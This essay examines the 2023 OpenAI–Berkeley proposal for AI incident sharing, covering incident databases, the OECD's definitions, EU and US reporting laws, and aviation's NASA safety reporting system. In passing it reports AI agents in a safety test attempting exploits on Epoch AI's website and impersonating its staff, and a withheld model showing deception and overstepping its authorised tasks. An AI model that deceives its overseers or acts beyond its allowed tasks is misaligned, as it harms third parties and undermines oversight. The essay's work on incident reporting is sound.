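# AI incident sharing as a confidence-building measure: the 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley proposal

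## What the 2023 workshop proposed

AI incident sharing means reporting an AI system's failure or misuse to competing companies, a trusted intermediary that collects reports, or a foreign government. An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm; a near miss could have caused harm but did not. Pilots, doctors and network engineers already share such reports to stop accidents from repeating. Between states, sharing could also help a government learn whether anyone ordered a rival's AI system to do something alarming.

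Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) proposed AI incident sharing in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop on AI and international security. The hosts were OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, led by Sarah Shoker, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, founded by Andrew Reddie. People from AI laboratories, government, academia and civil society took part. The proceedings list 23 names, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and some participants chose to stay anonymous. No named author gave a government or a Chinese organisation as an affiliation. Shoker and colleagues state that their claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation, so the text is not OpenAI policy or a commitment by any laboratory.

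A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that rivals take to reduce misperception and the risk of a conflict neither wants. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the term's entry into diplomacy to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The 35 signatories, from both Cold War blocs and the neutral countries, agreed, among other things, to give at least 21 days' notice of any military exercise involving 25,000 or more troops. A large exercise looks much like the start of an invasion, and early notice makes it less frightening. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki process, reports that states applied the measures selectively for more than a decade. They gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986,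 and observers attended 47.

Shoker and colleagues wanted confidence-building measures for foundation models, which are trained on vast data and which people can adapt to many tasks. They use the term "foundation models" loosely, to include language models and generative AI. They favor voluntary measures for their flexibility. A voluntary measure needs fewer negotiating parties than a treaty, can start small, and is easy to change or drop as the technology develops. It also suits a state that does not want to stake its full credibility on a formal agreement. Because private companies build most foundation models, companies as well as governments can carry out some of the measures.

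Besides incident sharing, the participants proposed crisis hotlines and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. They also proposed model, transparency and system cards, which document what a model is for and where it fails, and content provenance and watermarks, which help trace AI-generated material. Their other proposals were joint red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and table-top exercises that rehearse a crisis.

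### The passage on incident sharing

The paper discusses incident sharing in four paragraphs, directly after hotlines. Shoker and colleagues begin by noting that the electric vehicle, cybersecurity, aviation and healthcare fields already share reports of incidents and near misses to make new accidents less likely. They do not explain how any of these fields shares reports, who receives them, or what protects the people who file them.

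The workshop proceedings also cite an earlier proposal by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. Such an agreement would make it clearer how far a human intended a machine's actions. The proceedings give a collision at sea as an example.

On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the collision in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The commanding officer wanted a second sailor to share the work at the controls. A sailor tried to move only the propeller controls to the neighbouring station, but moved the steering there too by mistake. The helmsman believed that the steering had failed, although it worked throughout.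 A mismatch between the port and starboard throttles then sharpened the destroyer's turn into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

Shoker and colleagues attribute the John S McCain collision partly to the ship's new touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about their settings. Investigators found that the touchscreen design had made the errors more likely, according to the list of findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. But the NTSB's report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, lists the probable cause as weak Navy oversight, which left the crew with too little training and poor operating procedures.

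The Navy did learn from the collision. The NTSB issued seven recommendations in August 2019, two years after it happened. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy was preparing that same month to put physical throttles back on its destroyers, because sailors had overwhelmingly said in surveys that they preferred them. The Navy planned the first installation for the summer of 2020.

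The collision supports less of the proposal than its placement suggests. The ship's controls involved no AI, and nobody mistook the turn for an attack, so the case has little bearing on the concern about human intention raised just before it. It is a good example of learning from an accident with unfamiliar technology, but the main lesson stayed within one organisation. The US Navy owned every ship that needed the new throttles and had no competitor to worry about when it admitted that the old design was a mistake.

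Participants also wanted a database of cases in which a foundation model had caused trouble between states. Shoker and colleagues point to two similar public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository), which in April 2023 drew mainly on journalism. The new database might concentrate on unusual vulnerabilities and on emergent behaviours, meaning things a model does that its builders did not plan. Journalists can find a faked picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, one of the entries the proceedings mention, because it circulates in public, but they will seldom find a vulnerability that a company noticed in its own tests. A database with this focus would therefore depend on companies' willingness to report.

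Participants left open three questions about incident sharing. One was which model behaviours and misuses would count as an incident. Shoker and colleagues tentatively distinguish new and dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to manipulate users or design a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. A disinformation campaign is an event with a date and usually victims, but a company may find a dangerous capability in testing before anyone has used it, and would then have a discovery to report rather than an event. They do not pursue this difficulty.

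They also could not say why anyone would take part. Shoker and colleagues argue earlier in the proceedings that research to improve models' performance is separate from research to make them safer, so rivals can cooperate on security while keeping their performance work to themselves, and that commercial laboratories are often willing to publish safety tools for this reason. This seems right for a shared set of harmful requests that every model ought to refuse, but incident reports can also reveal information about performance. A company that reports a dangerous new ability in its latest model, for example, also tells its competitors that the model has it.

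The remaining question was how to ensure accurate reports while respecting intellectual property and users' privacy. Shoker and colleagues note that other industries use anonymisation and encryption, agreements with trusted third parties, access controls, nondisclosure agreements and security audits. Most of these protect confidential information, which makes reporting less risky. But apart from the audits, they do little to make reports accurate, and none provides an incentive to report.

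Experience with the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that both problems are serious. Its member states are supposed to submit forms about their biological activities as a confidence-building measure. Puscas describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent, partly because some states lack trained staff but more because some are unwilling to report. States also submit wrong information by mistake, because they run short of time or their agencies fail to coordinate. These errors can increase the suspicion that the forms are meant to reduce.

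### Who would run it

Shoker and colleagues suggest that some incident sharing could build on professional relationships between laboratories and be as simple as an informal meeting. Sharing among many parties might need a multilateral body to coordinate the collection of incidents. Participants compared this body to a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which collects reports of cyber incidents and coordinates the response. The comparison is a little odd because the proceedings exclude cyber risks, explaining in a footnote that the subject deserves its own forum.

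The conclusion of the workshop proceedings uses incident sharing as its example of a measure that somebody has to run. It needs funding and a reliable third party with enough staff to process reports and maintain the database. Participants suggested that the host could be a new office inside an existing agency, such as the US Office of Science and Technology Policy or one of its counterparts abroad, or a new international institution that would oversee compliance and distribute benefits to the states and laboratories that joined.

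Two of the workshop's groups independently suggested an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Shoker and colleagues call the analogy "potentially problematic" but give no reasons. One problem for incident sharing is that voluntary reporting depends on people admitting that things went wrong, and they will be slow to admit this to an inspector who checks whether they have kept the rules. The participants also suggested an institution to oversee compliance, which would face the same problem if it also received the reports.

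The benefits on offer were mostly access to shared resources. States that followed monitoring and verification norms would first get to use facilities for testing AI systems, and later receive data and subsidies for young companies' testing. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that access to more data may not attract the United States and China, which already have plenty. This is a large gap, because misreadings between these two countries would matter most. The offer appeals mainly to states with less AI industry and probably fewer incidents to report. Some of those may stay away too, since a country that thinks it is behind may expect any transparency measure to put it at a further disadvantage.

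Shoker and colleagues leave out two things that matter to anyone who wants to build on their paper. They cite the two public databases but not the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has worked on defining AI incidents, so their question about definitions has no official starting point. They also explain developers' need for secrecy only in terms of intellectual property and do not discuss legal liability, which a company's lawyers would probably raise first. A nondisclosure agreement may stop a competitor from exploiting a report, but it gives little protection against an injured customer who wants to use it in court.

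*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Reddie, Shoker and Walker, 2023), a summary of the proceedings published in September 2023, states that incident sharing requires careful preparation. It calls for roadmaps with timelines, a division of roles between the public and private sectors, and clear authority for the staff who would maintain each measure.

### Learning and reassurance

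Incident sharing can teach others how to prevent a failure, and it can reassure a rival that an event was not an attack. The proceedings do not distinguish between these two purposes, though a mechanism that suits one may be useless for the other.

People can learn from an incident even when its details are shared late. The recommendations from the McCain collision were still useful two years later because destroyers with the same controls were still at sea. The details can also be anonymous, since an engineer who wants to avoid a fault needs to know how it came about, but not which company suffered it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes sharing of this kind, in which organisations would anonymise and aggregate incident details, or restrict access to them, so that trusted peers could learn without seeing proprietary information about models.

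Under the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), published by the U.S. Department of State, the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to notify each other "immediately" of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They were to use the direct line between the two governments for urgent messages. The state whose weapon was involved also promised to make every effort to render it harmless. To reassure the other side, a notice had to be prompt and identify its sender, so an anonymous notice or a careful report two years later would have been useless.

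The McCain's collision in the Singapore Strait called for both an immediate warning and a later explanation. The ship's standing orders required the crew to warn nearby ships by radio if the steering failed, but nobody did. The investigators concluded that the tanker's master therefore lacked information he needed to avoid the collision. To be useful, a warning had to name the ship and go out within minutes, while the crew still misunderstood what was wrong with it. Explaining how the touchscreen contributed to the accident could wait for the investigation.

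A message sent quickly is also more likely to be wrong. Even when it is right, a rival has reason to doubt it, because a state that attacked on purpose might also call the attack an accident. Reports shared so that competitors can learn from them raise less of this suspicion, though a false report would still waste the competitors' time.

Readers have interpreted the proposal both as a way to learn from incidents and as a way to provide reassurance. Reddie and colleagues take the first view, describing incident sharing as an exchange between AI companies about failures, exploitations and vulnerabilities. Puscas records that when the UN institute gathered state delegates to discuss confidence-building measures in May 2024, the ideas included incident reporting "or some form of mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour". The signalling mechanism is closer to reassurance.

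The two jobs overlap when a private company's model causes an incident, because the company's government can reassure a rival state only if the company has already told it what happened. Shoker and colleagues come close to this point when they warn that policymakers may struggle to give other countries assurances if they are unaware of the capabilities within their own borders. A warning between states would then have to start with a developer reporting to its own government, and the developer may have reasons to keep quiet.

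## Which events count as an AI incident, and who records them

A developer has to recognise an incident before reporting it. In aviation this is fairly easy. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Business Rules* for its incident data define an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is seriously damaged, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. Less serious events count as incidents. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them.

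The two categories that Shoker and colleagues suggested, dangerous new capabilities and large-scale misuse, are very different from this. A capability that a company discovers in testing has not yet harmed anyone. Misuse does harm people, but often without any malfunction, as when a model follows a propagandist's instructions to write a thousand fake news stories.

Misuse now makes up much of the public record of AI incidents. In an early coding of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, 72 were accidents, only 4 were deliberate or expected, and 24 were unclear. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) put 64 of the 148 entries that the database's editors added between May and July 2026 into three groups that consist mostly of deliberate acts: scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual images. The coding schemes differ, and editors' choices affect both sets of figures, but a definition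 limited to accidents would clearly miss many incidents.

### Three public collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, often a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important part. Editors look for a specific event and for harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and they ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. They record allegations without ruling on their truth. They file a danger that has not yet led to such an event separately, as an "issue".

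Editors count a robot's dangerous behavior as near harm if it continues until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. They also normally exclude model errors that occur only in testing.

The AI Incident Database's numbering reached Incident 1618 at the end of July 2026 and Incident 1828 by mid-November. The number of distinct incidents may be slightly lower because editors sometimes merge duplicates.

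AIAAIC's editors also work by hand from public sources. According to a comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), they collect both incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, and classify them by risk, harm, sector, system and governance. Because controversies qualify, a system that provokes public objection may be included even if there is no identifiable victim.

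The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is far larger and mostly automated. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article, and each event gets the label given to most of its articles. Other steps add a summary, the type of harm and its severity, and merge similar events.

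Under the OECD's definitions, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

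The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so it counts a near miss as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database would call some near misses incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and found no consensus on the meaning of "incident" as of July 2025. Two governments could therefore agree to share "incidents" and have different events in mind.

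The monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026, according to the OECD, and about 19,565 in early December, an increase of nearly 30 entries a day. The AI Incident Database's editors added fewer than two a day between May and July.

Neither count measures how dangerous AI is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count combines how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI and how often a given amount of use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for US chatbot conversations in which the system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from three composite entries.

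Editors' interests affect the count too. Atherton came across reports of faked election videos in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press, which produced a cluster of entries from one small country. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but some of that growth may come from more reporting and more use of AI.

### What news reports miss

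All three collections rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event for journalists to report. Famous companies probably also get more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, and warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

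The bigger gap for incident sharing is in what developers don't disclose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse the incident reports that developers keep to themselves. A near miss in a test usually becomes public only if the company discloses it, somebody leaks it or the test affects an outsider.

Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database involved a test that affected an outsider. In late October 2026, the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating AI agents when they attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated Epoch AI's staff. Epoch AI published a report, and the database's editors added an entry for the incident. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers in the report because it had not independently verified which were involved. If the agents had attacked a dummy website, the event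 probably would not have qualified under the database's rules.

The database also includes military events, but its information about them is limited. In June 2025 an unmanned US Navy vessel reportedly capsized a support boat after receiving an inadvertent command. The database's editors added the incident about a year later. Another entry covers a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026. Its title describes the targeting system only as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. A rival government could learn little about anyone's intentions from either entry's title.

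The MIT AI Risk Repository includes a national-security assessment of incidents from the AI Incident Database. This assessment is perhaps the closest thing yet to the security database the workshop's participants wanted. But it reclassifies existing records, so it cannot add events that the press never covered.

Aviation records also have gaps, despite the field's clear definitions. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. It also cites research on US airlines in which past accidents helped predict later voluntary reports. A rise in near-miss reports may therefore mean that a crash has frightened people into reporting, rather than that flying has become more dangerous.

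### The OECD's reporting form

News articles also vary in what they cover, which makes incidents hard to compare. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard set of 29 criteria for reporting incidents, seven of them mandatory. The paper selected these from 88 criteria in four existing frameworks, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. It kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the four frameworks or supplied an essential detail.

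The questions fall under eight headings:

- incident metadata, such as the date, title and description
- the type, severity and impact of the harm
- the people affected and the AI principles at stake
- the economic sector
- the data and inputs
- the AI model
- the system's task and how autonomously it acted
- other information

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the questions about the model include whether the incident involved one model or several interacting models. Under "other information", people from the organisation that developed or deployed the system can describe what they did to stop or reduce the risk.

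Anyone can use the form, so it is better suited to collecting reports from the public than to finding out why a model failed. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) notes in slides for a workshop on AI incidents that causes are hard to determine from what people can observe. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that officials may need extra guidelines to obtain details of causes from people with privileged access. The OECD is still developing a process for people to submit reports directly to its monitor.

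### What the law requires

The law now requires some developers to report incidents. The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice has more detailed instructions for developers of these models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a few frontier developers.

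| Law | What to report | To whom | How fast | Confidentiality | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The 2024 text set a start date of August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules |
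| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice (systemic-risk models) | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | As above | In force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; model theft or loss of control that injures or kills someone; some deception by a model | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
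| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to publish reports | Not yet in force; starts in 2027 |

Only one of California's four triggers, the one on deception, does not require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

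A developer's report to a regulator can contain far more detail than a news story. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a draft of the EU code that called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the model outputs that led to the incident. This information would be valuable to other developers, but the law does not provide for sharing it with them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, EU reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. California's first summary is not due until 2027. The public has counts of news stories but no official figures on how many incidents developers have reported under these laws.

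Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026.

### Three cases

The fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which circulated in May 2023, is Incident 543 in the AI Incident Database. The entry's title links it to a reported dip in stock prices. The picture would probably also count as an incident under the OECD's definition because of the harm to communities. In December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applied the incident label to a much less serious fake, a picture that started dating rumours about two South Korean actors.

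In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is close to the proceedings' category of dangerous model behaviour, but it is also arguably a success, because the company's own checks caught the problem before release.

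The financial case is Incident 1824. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice cloning to take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims.

The table applies today's definitions to all three, and treats the RAISE Act as if it were already in force.

| | Fake Pentagon image | GPT-6.1 Astra | Taiwanese romance scam |
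|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | At most an issue | Incident |
| OECD | Incident, probably | Hazard | Incident |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably not reportable | Not reportable without serious harm or a serious security breach | Probably not reportable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not reportable | Possibly reportable in California, under the deception clause; unlikely in New York | Not reportable |

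The scam may have caused enough financial harm to count as serious under the EU's definition. But voice-changing software is not obviously a high-risk system or a systemic-risk model, and the losses are far below California's $1 billion threshold. It is unclear from the press reports whether GPT-6.1 Astra's deception took place outside a test designed to provoke it, or whether it was dangerous enough to meet California's standard.

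The laws would therefore probably not have applied to the two cases that harmed people, and might not have applied to the third. Journalists reported on all three, so the public collections could include them. If OpenAI had quietly fixed its model and released it on time, there might have been no public record of the problem.

### How broad the definition should be

The Federation of American Scientists argues for a broad definition, which would give agencies as much data as possible when they set standards. Its proposed voluntary US reporting hub would start with the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard, and would cover dangerous capabilities, such as those relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

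The OECD's monitor gives an idea of what else they would receive. Of nine entries dated 2 December 2026 at the top of its list, six were labelled hazards, and five of those recorded somebody giving a warning. In one, Elon Musk had told interviewers that AI could lead to human extinction, and the software listed the type of harm as "Physical (death)". A day earlier, the monitor had also used the hazard label for a real near miss with lessons for other governments, in which security teams stopped automated AI cyberattacks on two Greek ministries before they did any damage.

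With a narrow definition, the recipient doesn't have to do this sorting, and a company's lawyers know when they have to file. It also suits urgent warnings between states, where a stream of trivial messages could lead officials to ignore an important one. But it makes learning from near misses harder. If aviation had a rule like the EU's, which generally requires a report only after serious harm, an airline would not have to report a cockpit fire that its crew put out.

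Much of the clutter in the OECD's list comes from warnings, which have little to do with near misses. A reporting scheme could exclude most of them by requiring a specific event and an identifiable AI system, as the AI Incident Database does. The scheme should, however, include failures in testing and dangers that a built-in safeguard caught, which the database excludes, because other developers could learn the most from these cases.

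Dangerous capabilities probably need a separate list, because they are more like software vulnerabilities than accidents. Security researchers already list vulnerabilities in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a standard identifier, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The system held more than 141,000 entries when the Partnership on AI cited it as an inspiration for the AI Incident Database. But a public list of dangerous capabilities could help attackers, so access would have to be more restricted.

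## How competing developers can be brought to report

A developer may recognise an incident and still have good reasons not to report it. A report takes staff time, reveals something about the model to competitors and could be used in a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to other companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the incentive for reporting to each of the two older public databases as "None".

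### The incentive problem: an illustration

Suppose that five developers compete. A developer that reports an incident loses 3 units, and each of the five, including the reporter, gains 1 unit from the lessons. (The numbers are invented.) The group gains 5 units and loses 3, so the developers are better off overall if one of them reports. But the reporter loses 3 units and gains only 1, so it does not report.

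Suppose each of five developers has one incident to report. If all five report, each loses 3 units and gains 5, for a net gain of 2. But a developer that stays silent while the other four report gains 4 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, a developer is 2 units better off staying silent, so none of them report or learn anything.

A scheme could give developers a reason to report by reducing what a developer loses by reporting to less than 1 unit, or by penalizing silence by more than 2 units. It could also share the lessons only with developers that report, so that a developer would gain 2 units by taking part and nothing by staying out. But penalties and restricted sharing both depend on somebody noticing when a developer withholds a report, which is difficult if the incident happened in a private test. Anonymous reporting makes this even harder, unless an intermediary keeps a private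 record of who has contributed.

### What the borrowed remedies can do

Shoker and colleagues borrowed protections from other industries to address competitive secrecy, such as access controls on who can read a report and nondisclosure agreements on what readers can do with it. These can stop a rival's engineer from passing the report on, but the engineer would still learn what it reveals about the model.

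Sharing incident reports can compromise user privacy because the best evidence is often a log of somebody's conversation with the model. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the log, but the recipient can still read it. Anonymisation helps more, though Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. It is probably safer for a trusted third party to study the full log and pass on only a description of the fault.

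A third party can also improve accuracy by questioning the reporter before removing the name. Audits could go further by comparing a sample of a company's internal records with its reports. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). If competitors inspected each other's incident records, accuracy might improve, but the secrecy problem would get much worse.

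None of the borrowed remedies deals with legal liability, which later authors have treated as a central barrier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation does.

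A written report can hurt a company in court because it shows that the company knew about a fault, and when. A safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report from some penalties or lawsuits, can reduce this risk. A narrow safe harbour might keep the report itself out of court but let an injured person prove the same facts from other evidence, while a broad one would protect a company from the consequences of almost any fault it reported promptly.

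### How a pilot's report travels

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has the best-known safe harbour for incident reports. The system grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call and told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a Virginia mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board.

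The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes pilots who break its rules, started a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from reporting. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to receive the reports instead, and NASA has done so since April 1976.

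NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to a report. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can file one online or by post. Two analysts, often former pilots or controllers, screen it within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then removes identifying details, sends back the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Reports chosen for full analysis go into a public database without names.

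If a report describes a hazard, analysts can also alert whoever can fix it. A 2023 alert concerned two charts, one of them for controllers, that showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office confirmed the mistake and expected to correct the charts by October.

In return for filing, the reporter gets some protection. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

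- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

The returned strip lets a pilot prove the last point without NASA keeping a list of names. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

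Use of NASA's reporting system has grown from about 400 reports a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received more than 2 million reports, and NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

The evidence that ASRS makes flying safer is much weaker. NASA's briefing gives examples, such as the corrected charts and a promise by Los Angeles airport to enlarge a painted warning on its pavement, but it does not estimate how many accidents the reports have prevented. The number of reports also cannot show whether flying is getting safer. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an unsigned reference page, cautions that people often treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset when they are not. Processing the reports is also expensive. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that funding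 had been flat since 1997 and that only 20% of reports went through the full process.

### Cybersecurity and hospitals

Reporting in cybersecurity depends more on organisations than on individuals. The first computer emergency response team (CERT) opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet. When somebody reports a software flaw, a CERT's staff contact the software's maker, help coordinate a fix, and publish a warning so that users know to install it. Carnegie Mellon's team normally publishes after 45 days even if no fix is ready, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

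Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. A bank under attack might send its sector's centre the address of a malicious server, and the centre's analysts would warn other banks, often without naming the victim. Labels on each message show how widely recipients may share it. The bank risks relatively little by sharing this information, because it is reporting what a criminal did rather than a mistake in its own product.

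Even so, official audits of the US government's exchange for such warnings, Automated Indicator Sharing, have been discouraging. The 2015 law it operates under also gave companies some protection from lawsuits over what they shared. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more organisations had joined, but that the information often lacked the context they needed to act on it. The follow-up report, *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), found that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017 and the number of warnings shared had dropped by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. Legal protection was evidently not enough to keep organisations sharing when they got little in return.

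Hospitals provide another reason for caution. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's inspector general compared cases of harm that doctors found in Medicare patients' records with the reports hospital staff had filed. Staff had not reported 86% of the cases, mostly because they did not consider them reportable. Better protection against punishment would not have led staff to report events they did not consider reportable, though clearer instructions might have.

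AI developers could have similar trouble. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If an engineer sees an agent do something odd and restarts it without reporting it, the company's lawyers will never consider whether to disclose the incident. The hospital study also suggests a way to measure underreporting. An independent reviewer could search a sample of logs for incidents and count how many the company had reported.

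### How far the comparisons hold

ASRS works partly because the FAA has something valuable to offer. A pilot who makes a mistake risks having their licence suspended, and filing a report removes most of that risk. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to worry about how their employer will react, and ASRS-style immunity from a regulator would not protect them from that. A company might welcome immunity from fines, but only where the law already allows fines, and the ASRS waiver does not cover accidents.

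Airlines also have more to learn from one another than AI developers do, because many of them fly the same aircraft to the same airports. Each AI developer trains its own models, so a strange behaviour that arose from one company's training may never appear in another's models. But Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that many flaws transfer between models, so a trick for getting past one company's safeguards may well work on its competitors'. This makes it easier to justify sharing information about attacks than about accidents.

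Companies in both aviation and AI have some shared interest in public trust. A crash can make passengers nervous about every airline, and an AI disaster could bring regulation for every developer. But a smaller AI failure might just send customers to a competitor.

Anonymity protects AI developers much less than it protects pilots. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among those who filed 106,087 reports in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in May 2026, so a reader at one of them would know that an anonymous report came from one of the other five, and a detail about the model's tools or release date could reveal which one. An intermediary could remove those details too, but other engineers may need them to reproduce the fault. The intermediary could also release reports in batches, except for urgent warnings.

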